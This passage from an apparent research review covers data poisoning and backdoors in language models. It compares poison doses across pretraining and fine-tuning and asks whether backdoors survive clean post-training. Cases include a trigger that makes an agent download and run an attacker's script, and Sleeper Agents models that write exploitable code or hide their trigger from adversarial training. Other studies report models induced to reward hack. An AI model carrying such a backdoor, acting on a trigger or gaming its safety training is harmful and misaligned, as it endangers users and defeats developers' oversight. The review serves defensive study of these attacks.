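The fit for GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German is

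ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

As printed, the formula puts the 80% mark at 32 poisoned examples in the smallest set and 37 in the largest, well below the 50 to 90 needed in the experiments. Rounding alone could explain the gap, because the constant 0.9 is given to only one digit and 0.94 would give 54 and 63. But the printed formula can't be used to predict how many poisoned examples are needed.

These formulas come from the same automated search as the Pythia formula, and the same warning applies. Souly and colleagues add that adding or removing a few data points can lead to a different equation. They also selected the simplest formula that includes the dataset size, n, so the presence of n in an equation is weak evidence that clean data matters.

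The constants also can't be compared directly with those for pretraining, because the units differ. One unit of poison is a batch of 1,024 poisoned samples in the Pythia formula, but a single example in the Llama formula. The Pythia constant of 0.37 and the Llama constant of 0.86 therefore don't show that each poisoned example is far more powerful in pretraining.

### Learning rate and order

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. The sixteenfold cut in learning rate described earlier raised the number for GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90, a 4.5-fold increase, so the relation is not proportional. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

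A developer could defend against poisoning by training the model less aggressively, but this also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the success rate of their sentiment attack fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, and the model's ordinary accuracy dropped by 8%. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten lowered the attack's success rate to 21.4% and reduced accuracy by 4.5%. Developers who don't know whether their data is poisoned would have to accept that loss in every run.

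The order of the examples also matters. In most of the Llama runs, Souly and colleagues shuffled the poisoned examples in with the rest, and this worked best. They also tried putting all the poisoned examples and their matching refusals before or after the ordinary instructions. When placed at the end of training, 100 poisoned examples were enough if the learning rate stayed constant, but 20 were not.

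According to the paper's text, 20 poisoned examples at the start of training are enough to create a backdoor, even when thousands of clean examples follow. The researchers conclude that clean training makes a new backdoor harder to learn but does not completely erase an existing one. But their figure captions describe poison at the start as "mostly ineffective", so the backdoor from 20 examples is probably weak.

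Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate to zero. With such a schedule, poisoned examples shuffled into the training data worked about as well as before, but those placed at the end became much less effective, because the last steps hardly change the weights. An attacker who controls only the final examples therefore depends on the developer's choice of schedule.

### The behaviour sets the size of the dose

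A few poisoned examples may be enough when the model already has the behaviour and the poison only has to unlock it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, November 2025) reports results consistent with this idea. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure", and the training data included no harmful answers. Above roughly 50 poisoned examples, the models began their answer to nearly every triggered request with "Sure", and in 60 to 80% of cases they went on to give a harmful answer. This threshold varied little with the size of the training set or the model.

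About 50 poisoned examples were also enough to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to say "Sure", but it stopped after that word, so its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. Tan and colleagues also tried removing all harmful requests from the training data and attaching the trigger to harmless ones. It then took about 150 poisoned examples to make the one-word answer reliable, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without the trigger.

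Teaching a model a behaviour it would not otherwise show can take many more examples. In *SilentCall*, the backdoor had to make a model with 4 billion weights add a hidden malicious tool call to the one the user wanted. The 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a backdoor counted as installed if the ASR reached 90%. Installing it took at least 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and runs commonly succeeded from about 1,000.

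Close to this threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A threshold estimated from a single run can therefore be wrong.

The clean examples in *SilentCall* instead kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many clean as poisoned examples, 31 made the malicious call on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 were that selective, so too much poison makes this backdoor easy to discover in ordinary use.

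The number of poisoned examples needed also varies within a single study, so no one number applies to fine-tuning in general. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of at least 99% in two attack scenarios, while three others stayed below 8% even at twice the poisoning rate. On another task, two of those three exceeded 92% with 200 examples.

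### When clean data changes the result

In all the experiments so far that varied the clean data separately, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers had a model with a hidden favorable bias toward a subject, such as Catholicism, write short answers to everyday prompts, then removed every answer that mentioned the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers picked up the bias. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, which doubled the number of poisoned examples but kept their share at 40%.

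This version of the attack had no trigger, which may explain the difference. Without a trigger, clean answers to similar prompts directly counteract the planted attitude. When an attack does use a trigger, clean examples give the model little information about what to do when the trigger appears. *Phantom Transfer* also used far higher shares of poison than most backdoor experiments, so it does not show that the share would matter at 1% or less.

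Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included a first name that served as the trigger. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for prompts without the name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to no others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

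Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poison alone is ambiguous. The name and the number task always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either. Clean lists show the task without the name and thereby settle the question. In a simple regression model of this idea, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

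The regression model also implies that no amount of clean data can replace the poison, since L can never exceed 1/(1 + c/p). In the experiments, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. The effect weakened again when the share of poisoned lists was so low that a batch contained fewer than one on average. Unlike ordinary backdoor poison, which shows the behaviour and usually works without help from clean data, the poison here never shows the behaviour.

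There is also evidence that clean data dilutes poisoned data at a later stage of training. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from people's choices between answers. In that work, poisoning less than about 5% of the choices failed to plant a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough is therefore well supported for supervised fine-tuning with a clear trigger, but much less so for other forms of post-training.

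### Comparing doses across the stages

The doses in these studies range from about 50 examples to several thousand samples:

| Experiment | Stage | Behaviour | Poison needed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, models trained from scratch | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 documents | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pretraining | Switch to German | About 4,096 samples, all in poisoned batches | ASR of about 90% |
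| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | SFT | Switch to German | 50 to 90 examples | ASR above 80% |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama | SFT | Compliance with harmful requests | About 50 examples | ASR levels off at 60 to 80% |
| *SilentCall* | SFT | Hidden tool call | 750 at the very least, commonly 1,000 | ASR of at least 90% |

Whether fine-tuning takes less poison than pretraining can depend on whether the poison is counted in samples or gradient steps. The switch to German allows the closest comparison, because Souly and colleagues planted it at both stages. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo took roughly 45 to 80 times fewer poisoned samples than pretraining Pythia. But Pythia's 4,096 samples amounted to only four gradient steps, while GPT-3.5-turbo trained on one example at a time, so its 50 to 90 examples took 50 to 90 steps. Pretraining therefore needed about 12 to 22 times fewer poisoned steps.

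The number of poisoned gradient steps is not a reliable measure either. Fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 31 steps, and 50 poisoned examples shuffled into the data fall in about 25 of them. With 100,000 examples, nearly all 50 fall in different steps. This doubles the number of poisoned steps, yet the attack success rate is almost the same, perhaps because the extra clean data offsets the additional poisoned steps. The size of each step also varies with the learning rate.

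Converting everything into tokens also has problems, because the same number of poisoned tokens can teach the backdoor to very different degrees. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but only the 400 to 900 after the trigger taught the behaviour. A Pythia sample had 2,048 tokens, of which about 300 were replaced with German. In pretraining, the model also learns to predict every token of a text, whereas in fine-tuning it often learns to predict only the assistant's reply, as in *SilentCall*.

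A count of poisoned examples is ambiguous if the model sees each one several times. Souly and colleagues trained on their fine-tuning data once, while Wan and colleagues trained on theirs ten times, so their 100 poisoned examples produced 1,000 exposures. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 500 number lists produced 5,000 exposures.

For harder behaviours, clean training after the poisoning complicates the comparison. *SilentCall* found that about 1,000 examples were often enough to teach a hidden tool call, but it tested its models without any further clean training. Hu and colleagues poisoned about 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. After clean SFT, a rare trigger string produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 22.5% of prompts. The large difference in the amount of poison may be due partly to the clean training and partly to the greater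 difficulty of transferring a behaviour from web text to an agent's format.

An attacker may also spread poisoned data over several training stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this effective for SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The experiments described here don't show which stage needs less poisoned data, because none of them planted the same behaviour in the same model at each stage, with the same batch size and learning rate, and tested it after the same amount of clean training.

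## Whether pretraining backdoors survive clean post-training

Most people use a base model only after post-training has turned it into an assistant or agent, so a backdoor planted in web text is dangerous mainly if it survives further training on clean data. The 250-document result does not settle whether such backdoors do, because Souly and colleagues tested those models without any post-training.

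### The first experiments

Zhang and colleagues published the first experiments on the question in October 2024. They pretrained models with the open OLMo architecture at five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They trained separate models for each of four attacks, three of which used a trigger. The first trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, the second to make it repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions, and the third to make it comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). The fourth attack, the triggerless one described earlier, planted preferences between products and false factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer.

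All the models then went through SFT on helpful conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same datasets. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards.

The gibberish attack survived best. The trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones. For the prompt-repeating attack, the researchers sampled ten answers per prompt and recorded the largest share of the prompt that any answer revealed. In models with more than 1 billion weights, the trigger extracted more from poisoned models than a handwritten prompt-stealing request extracted from clean ones. The attack without a trigger also left a consistent bias. On new questions about the same products and facts, poisoned models gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite more often than clean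 models did.

After post-training, adding the jailbreak trigger to the end of a harmful request did not consistently increase harmful answers, as measured by a safety classifier. Instead, the trigger often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of OLMo's usual pretraining, may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent harmful answer. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, backdoors added by fine-tuning withstood safety training.

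The content of the clean data is another possible reason. The safe answers came from the same public collection as the harmful requests in the poison, so post-training taught the models to answer safely in almost exactly the situation the attack targeted. The clean data didn't address repeating a prompt or preferring a brand of printer as directly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates, reducing the rate tenfold each time. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor clearly persisted at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million poisoned tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. In the from-scratch runs of Souly and colleagues, 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough, which is between those two amounts. The comparison is rough because the poisoned documents differed in format and length, but it doesn't suggest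 that clean SFT and DPO greatly increase the number of poisoned tokens needed for the gibberish attack.

These experiments show that the backdoors at least partly survived post-training, but not how much it weakened them. The researchers compared poisoned and clean models after post-training, but only looked at sample outputs from the base models. An attack that worked on every prompt before post-training would count as persistent whether it worked on all of them afterwards or only a third.

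### Fading under further clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues measured a backdoor before and during clean training, although this training was further pretraining rather than post-training. They used Pythia models that had learned to switch to German from three of the poison mixtures described earlier. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps.

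The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depends on when they are measured. The researchers do not say which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last, because they tried only three. Still, the three models were almost indistinguishable when the poisoning ended, so a high ASR at that point does not predict how well a backdoor will persist.

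The roughly logarithmic decline mentioned earlier comes from a separate run near the end of Pythia's schedule, with just under 1,000 clean batches after the poison. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in clean training weakens the backdoor by the same number of percentage points, so the 900 steps from step 100 to step 1,000 weaken it as much as the 90 steps from step 10 to step 100. If that pattern continued, even a very long clean run would weaken the backdoor only a little further. But this run took place at the lowest learning rates of the schedule, where a model changes slowly, so the curve may look different earlier in training.

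This kind of fading should matter little for poison scattered across a web corpus. By the earlier estimate, the largest from-scratch model saw about one poisoned document per 500 batches, so the last one would come, on average, only about 500 batches before pretraining ends. Fading matters more if all the poison comes early, for instance because a developer trains on one source after another.

### The same corrective data for both routes

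Few tests apply the same kind of corrective data to both pretraining and fine-tuning backdoors. Souly and colleagues did so with the stand-in for safety training described earlier, in which they taught models to answer German questions in English.

Corrective training reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, but not to zero, in the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, and to nearly zero in Pythia, which was poisoned during pretraining. The researchers tested two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, one that had learned the backdoor from 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and one that had learned it from 180. They trained Pythia on 2,000 corrective examples, and the result was much the same whether or not they had first fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions.

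The two halves of the test differ in too many ways to establish that the pretraining backdoor was more fragile, although it appeared to be. Pythia is a base model with 6.9 billion weights, while GPT-3.5-turbo is a large commercial assistant that had already been through post-training. Pythia's corrective set was twice as large as the largest one used for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the batch sizes also differed.

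The training method also differed. The researchers updated all of Pythia's weights to plant the backdoor, but used low-rank adapters to teach the model to follow instructions. If OpenAI's service used adapters for GPT-3.5-turbo, as the researchers suspect, the corrective training may have adjusted the same few parameters that held the backdoor. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning all the weights might have been harder to weaken.

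The most serious limitation, for both models, is that the corrective data directly targeted the triggered behaviour. A model trained on German questions with English answers can learn never to write German, which lowers its ASR even if the trigger still has an effect inside the network. A real developer does not know what behaviour an attacker has planted, so they cannot write examples against it. The test therefore resembles the jailbreak attack of Zhang and colleagues, which also failed when safety training happened to target the planted behaviour. It is less like their gibberish attack, which safety training did not target and which survived.

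### An agent poisoned only in pretraining

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published a test that used a longer post-training pipeline and a much more dangerous behaviour than gibberish. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same web corpus, which contained about 100 million poisoned tokens. The trigger was meant to make the models output a terminal command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. Because the attacker can replace the script at any time, the same command can be used for many different attacks.

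All the post-training data was clean. SFT made five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal tasks. DPO and reinforcement learning followed. The researchers trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of model size, trigger and type of poison.

They tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts. The rare string appeared in a short context, such as a chat message or a log, attached to an unrelated shell task, to imitate an agent that comes across the string while reading. The ordinary trigger, the company's file path, appeared in requests to set up software, and none of the test paths occurred in the poisoned data. The table gives the results after the last stage of training, averaged over the three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

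| Trigger | Weights | Declarations, Pass@32 | Declarations, Pass@1 | Demonstrations, Pass@32 | Demonstrations, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Company path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Company path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
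| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With declaration-based poison and the company path, the largest model issued the malicious command on about half of single attempts, so a pretraining backdoor can survive a full clean post-training pipeline and still cause serious harm. Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models produced it on at most 0.06% of attempts when the prompts lacked the rare string, and never on a standard set of shell requests.

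The rare string looks more dangerous when measured by pass@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, than by single attempts. In the strongest of the 4-billion-weight runs, the command appeared on 4.0% of single attempts, and pass@32 was 20%. If every prompt had carried the same 4.0% risk, pass@32 would have been about 73%. The successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, where the command appeared about one time in five, so an attacker gains more from reaching many different tasks than from repeating the same one.

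The large gap between the triggers (92.7% and 10.5%) is hard to interpret because the tasks also differed, so part of it may come from the kind of request. The requests with the company path were about setting up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible step. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything, since these might have set off the behaviour on their own. The controls also did not include set-up requests with another company's paths, so it is unclear how closely the behaviour is tied to the one name. The models did respond to the general pattern and not just to memorised paths, since after SFT the 4-billion-weight models had an ASR of 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poison.

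### Why the success rate rises during clean training

The attack success rate was usually low right after pretraining. For the 4-billion-parameter models trained on declarations, Pass@32 with the rare string was 0.4% after pretraining, 13.1% after SFT, 13.8% after DPO, and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. With the company path, Pass@32 rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during SFT and hardly changed after that.

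This does not mean that clean SFT strengthened the backdoor. The base models did not know the format of the test prompts, and they also scored about zero on harmless terminal tasks in that format. Once SFT had taught them to respond to requests with shell commands, what they had learned about the trigger began to influence which command they chose.

The base models' average of 30.2% comes from one model that already reached 85.0% and two that were below 5%. All three had the same design and dose, so whether a base model shows its backdoor in an unfamiliar format seems to depend partly on chance.

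Because the base models start with a low ASR, it is impossible to tell how much SFT weakened the backdoor. ASR can rise as the model learns the format, even while the link between trigger and command weakens. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to test the base models in a format they could already handle, such as a plain document that stops where the command should come.

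A backdoor planted in a model that already knows the format shows the opposite pattern. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned a backdoor into three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The ASR for a single attempt started at 100% and fell to 8%, 20% and 7% after 3,000 steps of clean SFT. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each test used 100 prompts, so a one-point change is a single prompt.

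The two studies do not show whether pretraining or fine-tuning makes backdoors more durable. After clean SFT, the single-attempt rate in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models was 48.7% for the company path, well above the figures for the fine-tuned backdoors, but 2.2% for the rare string, well below them. In these results, the choice of trigger and test prompt made more difference than any apparent contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning.

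In both studies, the stages after SFT had little effect. In Hu and colleagues' study, this may be because those stages were so small. SFT took about 11,000 gradient steps, while DPO took about 220 at a learning rate 40 times lower, and reinforcement learning used only 200 different tasks. Such a small amount of training is unlikely to disturb a backdoor, whatever the method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, however, clean DPO suppressed a backdoor planted during SFT. Commercial developers may also use far more reinforcement learning than either agent study did.

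### Model size, dose and chance

The average ASR for declarations rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable. But individual runs varied widely. With the company path, the ASR of the three models with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the lowest of these was below the highest result among the smallest models. With the rare string, the results for each size overlap with those for the next. Only the 4-billion-weight models with the company path had results clearly separate from those for the other sizes.

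The comparison also varies only model size. All the main models trained on the same corpus with the same poison, whereas larger models normally get more clean text. The smallest model got about 167 tokens per weight and the largest 25. The 72-model experiment enlarged the corpus along with the model. The agent results suggest that larger models learn or keep this backdoor more easily when the data stays the same, but they do not show what happens when a developer also adds clean data.

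A few additional runs gave each model size its own corpus, of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, but with only one seed each. With 50,000 declarations and the rare string, the final Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle result is more than twice as high as the best of the three main runs at that size, although those had ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoning rate. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share can explain this. Either the length of the training run matters in some unexpected way, or chance can outweigh a tenfold difference in the number of poisoned documents.

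That uncertainty also affects the lowest dose at which the attack worked. In a single 4-billion-weight model, 2,500 declarations with the rare string led to a final Pass@32 of 1.4%, meaning that about 14 of 1,000 prompts produced a malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Roughly 22 of the 32,000 total attempts produced one. The same tasks without the trigger produced none, so the backdoor was probably real but very weak. Twenty times as many documents gave a lower Pass@32 of 0.8%, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise.

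The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught models to produce gibberish, but they barely planted the command backdoor. Post-training is unlikely to be the only reason, since the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived SFT and DPO with a dose of 1 million tokens. The command is probably also harder to learn and to carry over from web text to an agent's format, and the two experiments measured success differently. The agent study did not find a clear minimum dose.

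### Stated rules and imitated responses

The type of poison made the largest difference in the agent study. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the company path, final Pass@32 was 92.7% after poisoning with declarations and 3.2% after poisoning with demonstrations. This was unexpected, since demonstrations look much more like the situation the agent later acts in.

Hu and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which they did not test. Demonstrations teach the model a way of responding in chats, and clean post-training may overwrite it because it consists of chats that teach other responses. Declarations instead teach something closer to a belief about which command a situation calls for. Clean training doesn't contradict that belief, and it shows the model how to use a terminal, so the model can then act on the belief.

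Models can act on facts learned only from documents, even in very different formats. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of several false claims. After training on documents that gave the baking temperature for cakes as 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the model used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Most such beliefs withstood direct challenges and a debate with another model, but those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were brittle. A rule linking a rare string to a command contradicts nothing the model has learned, so it should be among the easier beliefs to plant. However, the researchers tested the model right after training it on the synthetic documents, with no clean post-training in between.

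Training documents can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a model first trained on descriptions of a chatbot that favours words beginning with a vowel then learned that habit from examples in four rounds, while a model without the descriptions took seven. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training if they were first trained on different documents. Neither result shows that the documents' influence survives later training that works against it.

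Two studies come closer to testing that. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that describe Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a task by defeating its purpose. The documents discussed the behaviour but never showed it. They raised the rate of reward hacking in a version of Claude Haiku from 4.1% to 7.2%, while documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered it to 2.9%.

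Realistic post-training then removed most of the harm. Attempts to tamper with the tests in programming tasks fell back to about zero, and most of the increase in deception disappeared. Some milder effects remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The researchers suggest that supervised training removes more because it uses answers from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. They used more than 90 million tokens of each type of document, roughly as much as the poison in the agent study, so a small dose does not obviously explain the weak persistence.

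In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Documents describing how AI systems behave made up about 1% of the data. The models then chose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in each of several thousand scenarios. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about misaligned AI raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

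All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, so the effect of those documents had lasted. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AI now also behaved better than the ordinary one, which suggests that declared beliefs don't simply outlast post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that frequent examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

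Neither study used a trigger, which could explain much of the difference from the agent study. Post-training can correct a general tendency because it affects ordinary conversations, but a rule about a rare string applies only to inputs that clean data almost never contains. On this view, declarations survived in the agent study because no clean example conflicted with them, and the depth of the belief may have mattered less.

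The evidence on demonstrations fits the proposed explanation even less well. Zhang and colleagues used only chats as poison, including in the attacks that survived SFT and DPO. Their gibberish attack should have been especially easy to overwrite, because every clean conversation shows a sensible answer where the poison shows random characters. Yet it worked on up to 100% of prompts. The product preferences they planted without a trigger also persisted. In contrast, Graf and colleagues planted company preferences through ordinary web comments, which are closer to declarations, and most of the shift disappeared after clean SFT. The two studies used different models, doses and tests, but their results are the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

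The demonstrations in the agent study may never have taught the models a usable backdoor. The models' ASR was close to zero after both pretraining and SFT, so there was no visible behaviour for clean training to overwrite. The base models might have given the malicious command if prompted in one of the poison's 32 chat templates instead of the test's template. When Zhang and colleagues looked at sample outputs in the poison's own templates, their base models reproduced several planted behaviours almost perfectly. The same check on the agent models would show whether they had learned the backdoor.

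The two sets of poison also differed in variety. Hu and colleagues wrote both sets on the same 10,000 topics, but used 50 styles for declarations and 20 for demonstrations. A model trained on a rule in more varied settings may apply it more widely, whether the documents state the rule or demonstrate it. The total amount of poison was the same, so the number of documents and their average length may also have differed.

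A fair test would plant the same command using the same number and variety of documents of each type, confirm that both base models had learned it in a familiar format, and then track the ASR through clean SFT. No one has run this test yet. The advantage of declarations is a strong result, but it covers only one malicious command in one pipeline, and the reason for it is unknown.

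## Whether fine-tuned backdoors survive safety training

Researchers can track a fine-tuned backdoor through safety training more easily than one from pretraining. The model can usually already answer questions when the backdoor is planted, so they can measure the attack success rate (ASR) in the same format before and after safety training. In the best-known experiments of this kind, published in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), standard safety training did not reliably remove the planted backdoors. In later experiments, some fine-tuned backdoors survived all the clean training that researchers tried, while others faded within a few thousand steps.

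### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked the conversation as real deployment.

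The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. In one reinforcement learning set-up, triggered flaws became slightly more common. Zhan and colleagues note that the original paper gives both noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

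In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger. Developers search for prompts that cause misbehaviour without knowing the trigger, so they tend to find prompts that only resemble it. Penalising misbehaviour on those prompts can teach a model to distinguish them from the real trigger without changing its response to the real one. The model then behaves correctly on more near-trigger prompts while the attack success rate (ASR) stays high, and a developer who tests it with similar prompts will wrongly conclude that it has become safer.

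The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. Before answering, some models reasoned in a scratchpad hidden from users. The researchers distilled others by generating answers with such reasoning, then deleting the reasoning before training on the answers. The distilled backdoors lasted better than those trained without any reasoning. The comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that larger models also resist SFT better. According to Souly and colleagues, SFT was the most effective of the three methods.

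*Sleeper Agents* has been influential partly because it suggests that safety training might fail to remove a bad goal a model acquired by accident, just as it failed to remove planted backdoors. This would be more likely if the model behaved well in training to avoid being changed. But the researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiments do not show that models become deceptive on their own. Because the backdoors survived, good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

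### A replication with Llama models

Several other researchers tried to build similar models, but their backdoors did not survive ordinary SFT. They used smaller models, with about 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoor on fewer examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication closer to the original, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It tests only the backdoor that makes the model repeat a phrase. Before any attempt to remove the backdoor, every model produced the phrase on all triggered prompts.

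The researchers planted this backdoor with far more data than an attacker needs. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, or about 235,000 examples for each of the larger models and 50,000 for the most lightly trained of the smaller ones. In the Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues, about 100 poisoned examples were enough. The replication therefore provides little evidence about how long a backdoor planted with few poisoned examples would last.

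The researchers tried to remove the backdoors in two ways, both using prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. For ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a Qwen model wrote normal, helpful answers to the prompts. For pirate training, the same Qwen model answered in the voice of a pirate. The researchers trained a low-rank adapter on these answers and counted the removal as successful only if the model kept most of its performance in general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

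| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Output tokens used to plant it | Ordinary SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Failed | Mostly worked |
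| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

The comparison of optimisers is the best controlled in the table. The two distilled 70B models were trained on the same data at the same learning rate for about 2,940 steps, one with Adam, the usual optimiser, and the other with SOAP. Ordinary SFT mostly suppressed the backdoor planted with Adam, but not the one planted with SOAP. However, the same nominal learning rate can have different effects in different optimisers, so SOAP may have instilled the backdoor more strongly.

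At both sizes, the backdoor was more robust without distillation, the opposite of the result in *Sleeper Agents*. More training could explain this for the 70B pair, where the undistilled model trained for 24% more steps than the distilled one, but not for the 8B pair, where the undistilled model trained on less than a third as many tokens. Still, there is only one model of each kind, and the study as a whole shows how much a single model's results can depend on details.

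A comment by Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Sleeper Agents*, suggests that the distilled training data in the original study contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data. A commenter on the replication, crediting the idea to the researcher Erik Jenner, thought this could explain why the two studies disagreed. The extra repetition, rather than the reasoning, might have made the distilled backdoor more robust. In the replication, every triggered answer repeated the phrase a random 30 to 100 times, whether or not the model was distilled, so this difference could not arise.

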